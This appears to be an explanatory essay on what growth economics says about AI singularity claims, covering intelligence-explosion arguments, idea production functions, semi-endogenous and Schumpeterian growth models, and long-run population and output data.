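# Accelerating change, event horizon or recursive self-improvement: what growth economics says about rapid AI-driven change

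## Three views of rapid change and the growth terms needed to test them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes the world much faster than ever before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes an earlier use from the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The word has since gained other meanings. Which one a speaker intends matters to economists because better technology is the main source of long-run growth in income per person, and they have spent decades studying how research produces it.

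People who say that AI will bring runaway change often mean several things at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity is "past the event horizon", that its present tools amount to "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and that progress is "one smooth curve". Those phrases come from three different arguments, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Economists now hear these claims directly. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Jack Clark (2026) published a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon", which he gave to economists, bankers and policymakers at that year's International Monetary Fund meeting.

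### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a fairly modest core claim and a much stronger one. The three schools cover most of what people argue about, though finer divisions exist. The list in *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), for example, separates technology that speeds up its own development from minds that improve themselves.

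The core claim of accelerating change is that technological change makes further change faster, while people still expect about as much change as they have already lived through. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive. Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the best-known version, with two feedback loops. Methods produced at one stage of progress help create the next, and a technology that becomes more effective attracts more money for its development. When one method reaches its limits, as shrinking transistors eventually must, another replaces it. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

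The event horizon view starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. Its core claim is that minds smarter than humans would therefore make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a smarter mind will do would take a mind at least as smart. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did. Vinge describes the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded" and says superhuman intelligence would bring it about, whether in computers, networks, people closely linked to machines or biologically improved brains. In his view, faster progress without superhuman minds would leave only a glut of technical riches.

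The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky's core claim is that intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that progress surges to superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

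Good's argument does not specify how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long the design would take. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats this as the main open problem. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the premise the argument needs, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Without something like this premise, self-improvement could start and still fade out. Yudkowsky sketches such a "fizzle", in which each equal step in performance requires a multiple of the computing power that the previous step took.

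Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, whether or not progress then accelerates. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term just as broadly, including for cases where humans still do nearly all the work or the gains quickly die away. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI progress keep accelerating. It is a software intelligence explosion if better algorithms alone drive it while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed.

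The three core claims are compatible: change has been speeding up, it will produce superhuman minds, and those minds will speed it up further and make the world very strange. Vinge's paper contains all three. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 because computer hardware was steadily improving. After that, he expected smarter minds to create still smarter ones on ever shorter time scales, and human models of the world to stop working.

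The strong claims cannot all be true. The strong event horizon claim rules out any forecast that extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. Such a forecast also conflicts with the strong intelligence explosion claim, which implies that progress should depart from the old trend once machines do the research. Predicting a surge that ends near physical limits conflicts with the event horizon claim too, because it describes the world after superhuman minds arrive. Kurzweil recognized at least part of the conflict and argued that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

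### Growth rates and the shapes of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. At 2% a year, output doubles in about 35 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years, and after 35 years it is nearly ten thousand times as large.

Output can grow because technology improves or because there are more workers and machines. Economists separate the two using total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of an economy's technology. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so if output grows by 3% while labour and capital together grow by 2%, TFP has grown by about 1%.

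AI has no such agreed measure, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Ord gives the example of computer chess, where the standard Elo rating is a logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. The same improvement is therefore a straight line in Elo points and an exponential curve in strength. Partly for this reason, many models of AI research use the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing, instead of intelligence.

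Whatever the measure, call its level A. A simple equation then describes how strongly A feeds back on its own growth:

dA/dt = k · A^x

The left side is the amount added to A per unit of time, k is a constant, and the exponent x sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k · A^(x−1). If x is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises: doubling A less than doubles the yearly addition. If x equals 1, the growth rate never changes. If x is above 1, every advance raises the growth rate, and the next doubling comes sooner. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at first by 2% a year:

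| x | Growth rate when A doubles | Length of the first three doublings | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 41, 59 and 83 years | Grows for ever, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | Stays at 2% | 35, 35 and 35 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% | 29, 21 and 15 years | Reaches infinity after 100 years |
| 2 | Doubles | 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years | Reaches infinity after 50 years |

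Economists who study research use a longer version of this equation, called the idea production function, which includes research effort as a separate factor. The simple form is enough to define the main patterns.

Exponential growth is the case where x equals 1. It may be fast or slow, but its percentage rate stays constant. The strong intelligence explosion claim says each improvement leads to "more than one further improvement", but that alone does not make the growth rate rise. Yudkowsky compares the process to the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which is exponential growth. For the growth rate to rise, the multiplication factor must increase or each round must take less time.

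For any x above 1, the equation gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model must fail before that date, because some limit that the equation leaves out takes over. A hyperbolic curve may still fit well for a time, perhaps across a very large range of capability, and describe growth over that range better than an exponential.

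With double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A rate of 2% that doubles every ten years reaches 64% after fifty years, but it is finite on every date. Kurzweil describes this pattern, writing that growth becomes so fast that it looks infinite to people living through it, while mathematically "the growth rates remain finite". No value of x produces double exponential growth. Ord gets it by replacing the power of A with A multiplied by its own logarithm, a form that falls between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

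Both hyperbolic and double exponential growth are superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises without limit as the quantity gets larger. An observer therefore cannot tell from a few years of rising rates whether the quantity would become infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, which never reaches infinity however long the pattern continues.

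A one-off rise in the level of output looks like acceleration only for a while. Suppose AI makes every worker 20% more productive over ten years and then adds nothing more. An economy that used to grow at 2% a year grows at nearly 4% for that decade, then returns to 2%, permanently a fifth larger than it would have been. Someone looking at the data in year eight could easily mistake this for the start of a much larger change. A one-off rise in the growth rate has a larger effect, though it is still not an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made research run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without changing the basic shape of the curve. Progress at that pace might still be dangerous.

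### Two meanings of explosive growth

In economic models, explosive growth means growth whose rate keeps rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly defines a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps raising the growth rate of AI technology while other inputs stay fixed. Another possible definition is technology reaching infinity in finite time. The two definitions are equivalent in that paper's model but not in general, because a double exponential has a growth rate that keeps rising but never reaches infinity in finite time.

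In forecasts, "explosive growth" usually refers to a speed. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines it as world output growing by 30% a year, compared with about 3% since 1900. Davidson calculates that at 30%, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also requires world output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so that a rebound from a crash doesn't qualify. For example, an economy that lost 40% of its output and then grew by 35% would still be 19% below its old peak.

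Growth can be explosive in one of these senses but not the other. A forecaster would call an economy that grew by exactly 30% every year explosive, but a theorist would call it exponential because its growth rate is constant. If the growth rate instead started at 2% and rose each year by 1% of its current value, to 2.02% in the second year, growth would be explosive in the theorist's sense but would take around 270 years to reach 30%.

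In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect forecasts by people close to the AI industry that range from 10–15% a year to annual doublings of the economy. Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capability is already under way, but they regard 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline for growth in advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years. Whether or not they are right, these two views are consistent, because the efficiency of AI software and the output of an economy are different quantities and can follow different curves.

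### The three views as testable statements

Put in these terms, each view makes a claim that evidence could count against. The event horizon view is the hardest to put this way because its core claim, that the future will be different in kind, has no obvious counterpart in growth data. The table uses the view's strong claim instead.

| View | As a statement about growth | What would count against it |
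|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Growth rates rise over the long record, along curves smooth enough to date future advances | Growth rates that stay level or fall for generations; dated forecasts that miss |
| Event horizon | Once AI surpasses human minds, forecasts from earlier data and models fail, even for broad quantities such as output growth | Broad forecasts that remain accurate after that point |
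| Intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement | Better AI adds enough research to overcome diminishing returns, so that x is above 1 | An x of 1 or less even when AI does all the research |

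## How growth models turn research into growth

The exponent x combines three things that can vary independently: how much existing technology helps researchers, how many researchers there are, and whether their number rises as the economy grows. Growth models that include research explicitly represent each of these separately. They start from the property that distinguishes ideas from other inputs to production.

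### Why ideas give increasing returns

Most inputs are rival, meaning that one person's use prevents another's. If a computer makes one worker more productive, making a million workers more productive takes a million computers. Ideas are nonrival, so once somebody has written a spreadsheet program, a million people can use it at the same time. The economist Charles Jones explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than on ideas per person.

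Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, distinguishes skills from ideas by comparing the ability to add with a design. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, just as a second computer costs as much to build as the first, and the skill is lost when the person dies. A design costs almost nothing to copy and outlives its inventor, so the stock of designs can keep growing even though human lifetimes are finite.

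Nonrivalry produces increasing returns, so doubling every input more than doubles output. Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. One factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles this to 4 million megabytes using the same design. If 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive, then doubling the engineering time, factories and workers would triple the original output to 6 million megabytes.

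A firm that sold its drives for only what each one costs to make would never recover the cost of designing them, so in Romer's model a patent lets the firm charge more. Other engineers can still study the drive and use what they learn in a different product. This free use of earlier knowledge is how technology feeds back into research.

### The idea production function

Let A be the level of technology, on a scale where output per worker is proportional to A, and let R be research effort, such as the number of researchers. The idea production function is

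dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace, and the exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5.

The last term contains the effect of past discoveries on new ones, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology, g:

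g = δ · R^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, each further percentage gain gets harder as technology advances. The table shows what happens when technology doubles while research effort stays fixed, in which case x is 1 − β.

| β | Yearly addition to technology | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.8 times as large | Rises by 41% |
| 0 | Twice as large | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as large | Falls by 29% |
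| 1 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 3 | A quarter as large | Falls to an eighth |

When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries therefore still help. Researchers add more each year in absolute terms, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. When β is above 1, the absolute additions shrink too.

### Constant research or growing research

In Romer's model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is δ · R and a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth for ever. The reasoning is partly plausible, since an engineer today achieves more than an equally educated engineer a century ago because there is more knowledge to draw on. But the result holds only if research productivity rises in exact proportion to A. Romer justified this assumption mainly by its convenience and by the lack of evidence, at the time, that research opportunities were diminishing. He conceded that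 "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result".

Romer kept the population and its total skills fixed. If the number of researchers instead grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially with it, which is double exponential growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this. By the count in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006), the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. The growth rate of output per person had not risen, though under the equation with β = 0, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised a 2% growth rate to 10%.

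Jones kept most of the model and let β be above zero. The long-run growth rate then follows in a few lines. Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. In the equation for g, the numerator R^λ grows at the rate λn, and the denominator A^β grows at the rate βg. The growth rate of technology can stay constant only if these two are equal:

βg = λn, so g = λn/β

Growth also moves towards this rate from either side. If technology grows faster than λn/β, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than research effort can offset, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, research effort more than offsets the rising difficulty, and growth picks up.

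Human research effort can grow faster than the population for a while, as a larger share of people become researchers, but that share cannot pass 100%. In the long run, n therefore equals the population growth rate. Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The relevant population is roughly that of all countries that contribute ideas. Jones warns against applying the formula to a single country, since a country like Luxembourg also grows by using ideas from elsewhere.

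Without population growth, technological progress in this model continues, but its percentage rate falls towards zero. If β = 3 and technology is growing at 2% a year when the number of researchers stops rising, growth slows to 0.5% a year after fifty years. The outcome is worse if the population shrinks. In the standard models that Jones examines in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), living standards then stagnate as the population shrinks towards zero.

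Jones thinks that, among humans, better researchers can replace additional ones only up to a point. If each year of education raises productivity by 5%, 20 years make a researcher about 2.7 times as productive, but the next generation, with the same 20 years, is no better. Quality alone could sustain exponential growth only if children whose parents had twice the skills learned twice as much in every hour of school.

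The two models also differ in how exactly their assumptions must hold. Constant research produces constant growth only if β is zero. Any other value eventually breaks this result, and the further β is from zero, the sooner that happens. Starting from 2% growth with fixed research effort, β = 0.1 would halve the growth rate in 500 years, while β = −0.1 would send technology to infinity in the same time. If β were very close to zero, Romer's model would therefore remain a good approximation for generations, as Jones (1998) also grants in *Growth*.

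Semi-endogenous theory also assumes an exact proportion, in its case between the size of the population and the number of people added each year. Jones defends this assumption as a fact of biology, since cells and people reproduce in proportion to their number, and there is no similar reason why ideas should.

### What a tenfold increase in researchers does

Suppose λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort grows by 1% a year. Technology then grows by 1% × 1/3, or 0.33% a year. Now suppose the number of researchers jumps tenfold overnight and afterwards grows by 1% a year as before.

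The growth rate also jumps tenfold, to 3.33%, and then starts to fall, because technology is now growing faster than research effort. In steady growth, the level of technology is proportional to R^(λ/β), so the tenfold jump in research effort eventually raises technology to 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times the level it would otherwise have reached.

| Years after the jump | Growth rate of technology | Level compared with no jump |
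|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33% | 1.00 times |
| 10 | 1.80% | 1.23 times |
| 50 | 0.73% | 1.66 times |
| 100 | 0.50% | 1.88 times |
| Eventually | 0.33% | 2.15 times |

An economy with ten times as many researchers ends up permanently richer, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged. Each further tenfold increase would multiply technology by another 2.15, but the extra research effort has to come from somewhere. With these values, doubling technology always takes an eightfold increase in research effort. An increase in research, however large, therefore doesn't produce explosive growth on its own.

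It can still look like one for a long time, and how long depends mostly on β. Jones calculates how long an economy that starts at 2% growth takes to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1%. It takes 14 years with β = 3 and 203 years with β = 0.2, which is close to the value for computer chips.

Most modern growth may be of this temporary kind. In a rough accounting for the United States since 1950, Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in income per person to population growth. A rising share of people in research contributed 0.7 points and longer schooling 0.5. The rest came from a larger share of people in work and better use of talent as discrimination declined. The four sources other than population growth cannot keep rising for ever. The split between population and research intensity is an estimate that assumes λ/β is one third.

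### When growth explodes

In the example, research effort rose for reasons outside the model. The result can change completely if better technology itself increases research effort.

Suppose machines can do research, so that R rises in proportion to the stock of machines, and that the stock of machines rises in proportion to output. If people still do the essential work in the rest of the economy and their number is fixed, output is proportional to A. R^λ then becomes A^λ, up to a constant, and the idea production function becomes

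dA/dt = k · A^(1 + λ − β)

Here x is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r, the returns to research, is above 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, x is 1.5 and growth is hyperbolic. With λ = 1 and β = 3, x is −1, and each doubling of technology halves the yearly additions even though machines do all the research.

In general, growth explodes when the inputs that grow with output together have increasing returns. The test is whether the yearly addition to technology more than doubles when technology doubles and every input that grows with output adjusts. If it does, the next doubling comes sooner. Inputs that do not grow with output, such as land, stay fixed in this test. So does the population in modern economies, since richer countries do not have more children. The increasing returns in the disk-drive example are not enough for an explosion because the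 firm could double its workers, but a richer economy does not automatically have more workers.

Machines used in ordinary production strengthen the feedback, because better technology raises output, output pays for more machines, and the machines raise output again. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out the condition for a fixed population. Let output be proportional to A · K^α, where K is the stock of machines and other capital, and let research depend on K^ξ in place of R^λ. If capital stays proportional to output, then K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and substituting this into the idea production function gives explosive growth when

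ξ/(1 − α) > β

Suppose β is 1. With α at one third, ξ must be above 0.67 for growth to explode, so research has to respond strongly to extra machines. If automation raised α to 0.8, any ξ above 0.2 would be enough. Growth can therefore explode without either production or research being fully automated. The same algebra applies to people when population rises with output, as it did when extra food meant more surviving children. Trammell and Korinek note that economists have used it to explain accelerating growth before the industrial era.

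### Research spread over more products

A rival group of models explains, without assuming that ideas get harder to find, why more researchers did not bring faster growth. Economists call them second-wave endogenous models, or Schumpeterian models after Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new products and firms displace old ones. In these models, research can improve an existing product or create a new one. A larger population supports more products, which spreads researchers more thinly across them.

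If B is the number of products, growth depends on researchers per product:

g = δ · (R/B)^λ

If a million researchers work on 10,000 products, each product has 100 researchers. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, each product still has 100, and productivity grows at the same rate as before. The greater variety of goods makes people somewhat better off but does not make growth accelerate.

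Within each product line, β is zero as in Romer's model, so a constant population can sustain growth indefinitely. Moving a larger share of the workforce into research raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in semi-endogenous theory it raises only the level of technology. These results require the number of products to grow at exactly the same rate as population. Jones shows that if the number of products grows more slowly, research per product rises and growth accelerates after all. If it grows faster, research per product falls and long-run growth again depends on population.

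Aggregate American data from the second half of the twentieth century gave these second-wave models some support. Ha and Howitt found that the growth rate of R&D labour had fallen more than threefold since 1953 without any dramatic fall in TFP growth. Semi-endogenous theory predicted a slowdown that did not occur. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000, the kind of stability these models associate with steady growth. *Scale effects in endogenous growth theory* (2006) found a similar pattern in workplaces, where total R&D employment rose from 1964 to 2001 but R&D employment per establishment had no long-run trend.

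This evidence has weak points. An establishment is a crude stand-in for a product line, since one factory can make many products. The missing slowdown is strong evidence against a β of 3, which should have pulled growth down within a few decades, but much weaker evidence against a β of 0.2. This argument also depends on counting research correctly, and Jones suspects that official figures leave out a good deal, including the work of starting new firms. American productivity growth did slow from about 2003, soon after Ha and Howitt's series on R&D spending ended. One slowdown can have many causes, but their forecasting test would look less favourable to second-wave theory if it included those years.

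The main evidence against second-wave theory comes from individual technologies and firms, where the theory needs β to be zero but Jones reports that each percentage improvement takes more and more research. Its defenders can point to a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in which firms run out of improvements to their own technology and close, and new firms arrive with different technologies that still have room to improve. In the model, research on any one product gets harder while the economy as a whole keeps growing at a constant rate. A study that follows existing products can't rule this out.

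A newer objection is that these models imply enormous waste. If spreading researchers over many products holds growth back, concentrating them on a few should speed it up enormously. The economist Philip Trammell points out in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that in almost all second-wave models, shrinking the range of products quickly enough would produce unlimited output in very little time. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) reports the less extreme result that, under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as making everyone about 100 times richer. It is hard to believe that every government and large firm has overlooked such an opportunity.

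The models can avoid this conclusion if extra researchers on the same product achieve very little. But then the crowding of researchers explains most of why growth has not accelerated, and the growing number of products explains little. Trammell judges that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the decline in progress per researcher. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which favours semi-endogenous theory but does not rule out its rival.

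### What automated research would change

The choice of theory matters more if machines take over research. In Romer's model, where β is zero and research effort is not spread over products, research effort that rises with technology always produces an explosion. In semi-endogenous theory, if the rest of the economy still depends on human labour, it does so only when λ is larger than β.

Trammell and Korinek show that automating research still raises long-run growth below that threshold, from λn/β to λn/(β − λ), where n is now population growth. In the example with λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 1%, growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5%. It could be much faster during the transition, since the research workforce could grow many times over in a few years if machines can join it.

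Another limit on growth in second-wave models is how much extra researchers can speed up work on a single product. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If each product's efficiency has a maximum growth rate, automating research can raise growth towards that maximum but not past it. Automating production as well would let machines build more machines at an ever faster rate, but in Trammell's analysis even that gives at most double exponential growth. The maximum rate for each product might rise, though, if better technology let machines work together more effectively than human teams do.

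The need for profit also limits how much growth can accelerate. An innovator earns money only until somebody else produces a better version, so if innovations came faster and faster, each would have less time to pay for itself. Firms would stop investing before growth exploded. Trammell and Korinek point out that many Schumpeterian models already treat capital as the only input to research, which amounts to complete automation, and still have steady growth. They also describe a model in which automating one of two stages of innovation lowers growth, because it shortens the time during which the other stage is profitable. Because this limit works through incentives, it would be weaker for research that governments fund or that one company does for its own use.

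Trammell considers it much less plausible that the growing range of products has wasted most research effort. If it has, though, automated researchers could bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of earlier generations.

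## Accelerating change and the long record of growth

For most of history, people were the input that grew with output. Better farming kept more children alive, and some of those children had new ideas about farming. This gives accelerating change a plausible mechanism and thousands of years of history to test it against. The view holds only if growth has sped up over that time, smoothly enough for forecasters to extrapolate, and is still speeding up.

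Whether change is accelerating can depend on which quantity is measured. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad treats naming that quantity as the first step in stating any singularity claim. Long-run studies mostly use world population or world output, whereas Kurzweil relies more on measures of technology itself.

### Population growth since prehistory

The electrical engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, whose 1960 curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, started from a weakness in the exponential model. In that model, two groups that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% when combined, as if their members had no effect on one another (Roodman, 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). But people copy each other's inventions, so the growth rate may depend on the size of the population.

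On the resulting curve, world population is roughly a constant divided by the number of years left until 2026. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, gives the constant as about 180 billion. For 1960, with 66 years left, the formula gives 2.7 billion people, and the actual number was 3.0 billion. For the year 1 it gives about 90 million, around half of a common later estimate. The curve stopped fitting soon after publication, because world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The predicted date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive.

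Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the pattern an economic explanation. Every person in the model has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast. Technology in turn limits population, as Thomas Malthus argued. When better tools raise incomes above subsistence, the population grows until the limited supply of land pushes income per person back down. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, and the growth rate of population is proportional to that of technology. Population N therefore follows

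dN/dt = k · N^2

This is hyperbolic growth with x = 2. The model can also allow for ideas getting harder to find. If land's share of output is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, technology has to improve by only 26% to support twice as many people at the same income. The number of potential inventors therefore rises much faster than technology. In the idea production function's terms, x is 1 + λ − β/3, so with λ = 1 growth accelerates for any β below 3. When machines do the research but a fixed number of people do the other work, β has to be below 1 for growth to accelerate.

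Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Population explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when longer periods were given more weight. When Kremer let the exponent x vary, his estimates ranged from 1.9 to 2.4. At 8 billion people, the fitted line gives population growth of more than 4% a year, about four times the actual rate.

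World history is only one case, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the connected lands of Africa, Europe and Asia. Regions with more land, and therefore more people at the start, later developed more advanced technology and denser populations. This test depends much less on estimates of ancient world population, but it has only a handful of cases, and larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

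Even very poor data show that population growth sped up. By Kremer's figures, it was less than 0.00073% a year before farming, 0.037% between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and about 2% in the 1960s. If the population had grown at 0.037% a year through the 190,000 years before farming, it would have grown by a factor of more than 10^30. The estimates can't plausibly be wrong by that much, so average growth before farming must have been far slower.

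### One smooth curve or several jumps

A sharp rise in growth rates over 200,000 years could still have come in a few jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted that pattern to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE. Most of the estimates came from the economist Brad De Long, who had derived the early ones from population figures. Hanson's preferred model has three periods, or modes, of exponential growth.

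| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model allows a new mode to replace the old one quickly or slowly. In the best fit, farming displaced hunting abruptly, while industry took over so gradually that it became the larger part of the economy only in 2020. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, but the comparison favours Hanson's model because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. The doubling time of 6.3 years in the last row is also hard to reconcile with recent experience, because it means growth of almost 12% a year and the world economy has not been moving towards that.

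Roodman instead fitted one curve, with an allowance for chance, to world output since 10,000 BCE. The early figures multiply estimated population by estimated income. For 10,000 BCE, 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year make $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars. By 2019, output had reached $73.6 trillion. Roodman wrote the paper in 2020, and it appeared on a preprint server only in May 2026, so the data stop before the pandemic. In simplified form, the model for output Y is

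growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here, s sets the pace and δ is a constant drift, usually downward because skills and equipment decay. B is x − 1, so growth accelerates if B is above zero. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years also delays everything that depends on the wheel. Earlier studies had added random errors to a finished curve, which leaves out these lasting effects.

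Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from 2019 output, the model has output reaching infinity by 2047 in half of its possible futures, and the probability that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories, which is a good fit for so few parameters.

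A harder test is to fit the model only to earlier data and see how well it predicts the next figure. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language account of the work, reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions each time, and that the figures since 1990 were low. The model therefore underestimated growth in the nineteenth century and has overestimated it recently, whereas its errors should be scattered at random if it were right.

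### How much the ancient figures can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early figures can reveal any curve. The population estimates that Kremer used for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and other datasets offer little independent support. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for all estimates before 1500. In a passage Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

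Kremer's population table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. These figures imply that growth rose from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. But if the population in the year 1 was 231 million, 36% more than Kremer's figure, growth was 0.041% a year in both periods and did not accelerate. HYDE, a widely used historical database, gives an uncertainty of 75% in either direction for that year.

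Roodman tested whether such errors matter by raising or lowering the whole series, changing the oldest figures most. The median explosion year moved only to 2043 or 2050. This is reassuring about errors that all point the same way, but less so about separate errors in individual figures, which can create or remove an acceleration between two dates.

The choice of period matters too. When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population data ending in 1700, the estimate of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes the exponential case of zero. Much of the evidence for a curve therefore comes from the last three centuries. Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains those centuries at least as well. Unlike industrial societies, farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy, few of their people could read, and they had hardly any organized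 research. Part of the rise in population after 1500 may also have been a one-time gain, because potatoes and maize from the Americas let the Old World feed more people.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. He argued that if the early data are too poor to use, they can't count against a smooth curve, and that the better data since 1500 do show acceleration. He also argued that a model with several separate growth periods has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. And if many different changes caused the Industrial Revolution, he added, somebody has to explain why they all happened together. Garfinkel answered that historians do find that these changes happened together, and that some plausibly caused others. For example, high British wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour.

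Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above zero gives superexponential growth. Garfinkel accepted this point. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that those episodes may all be over.

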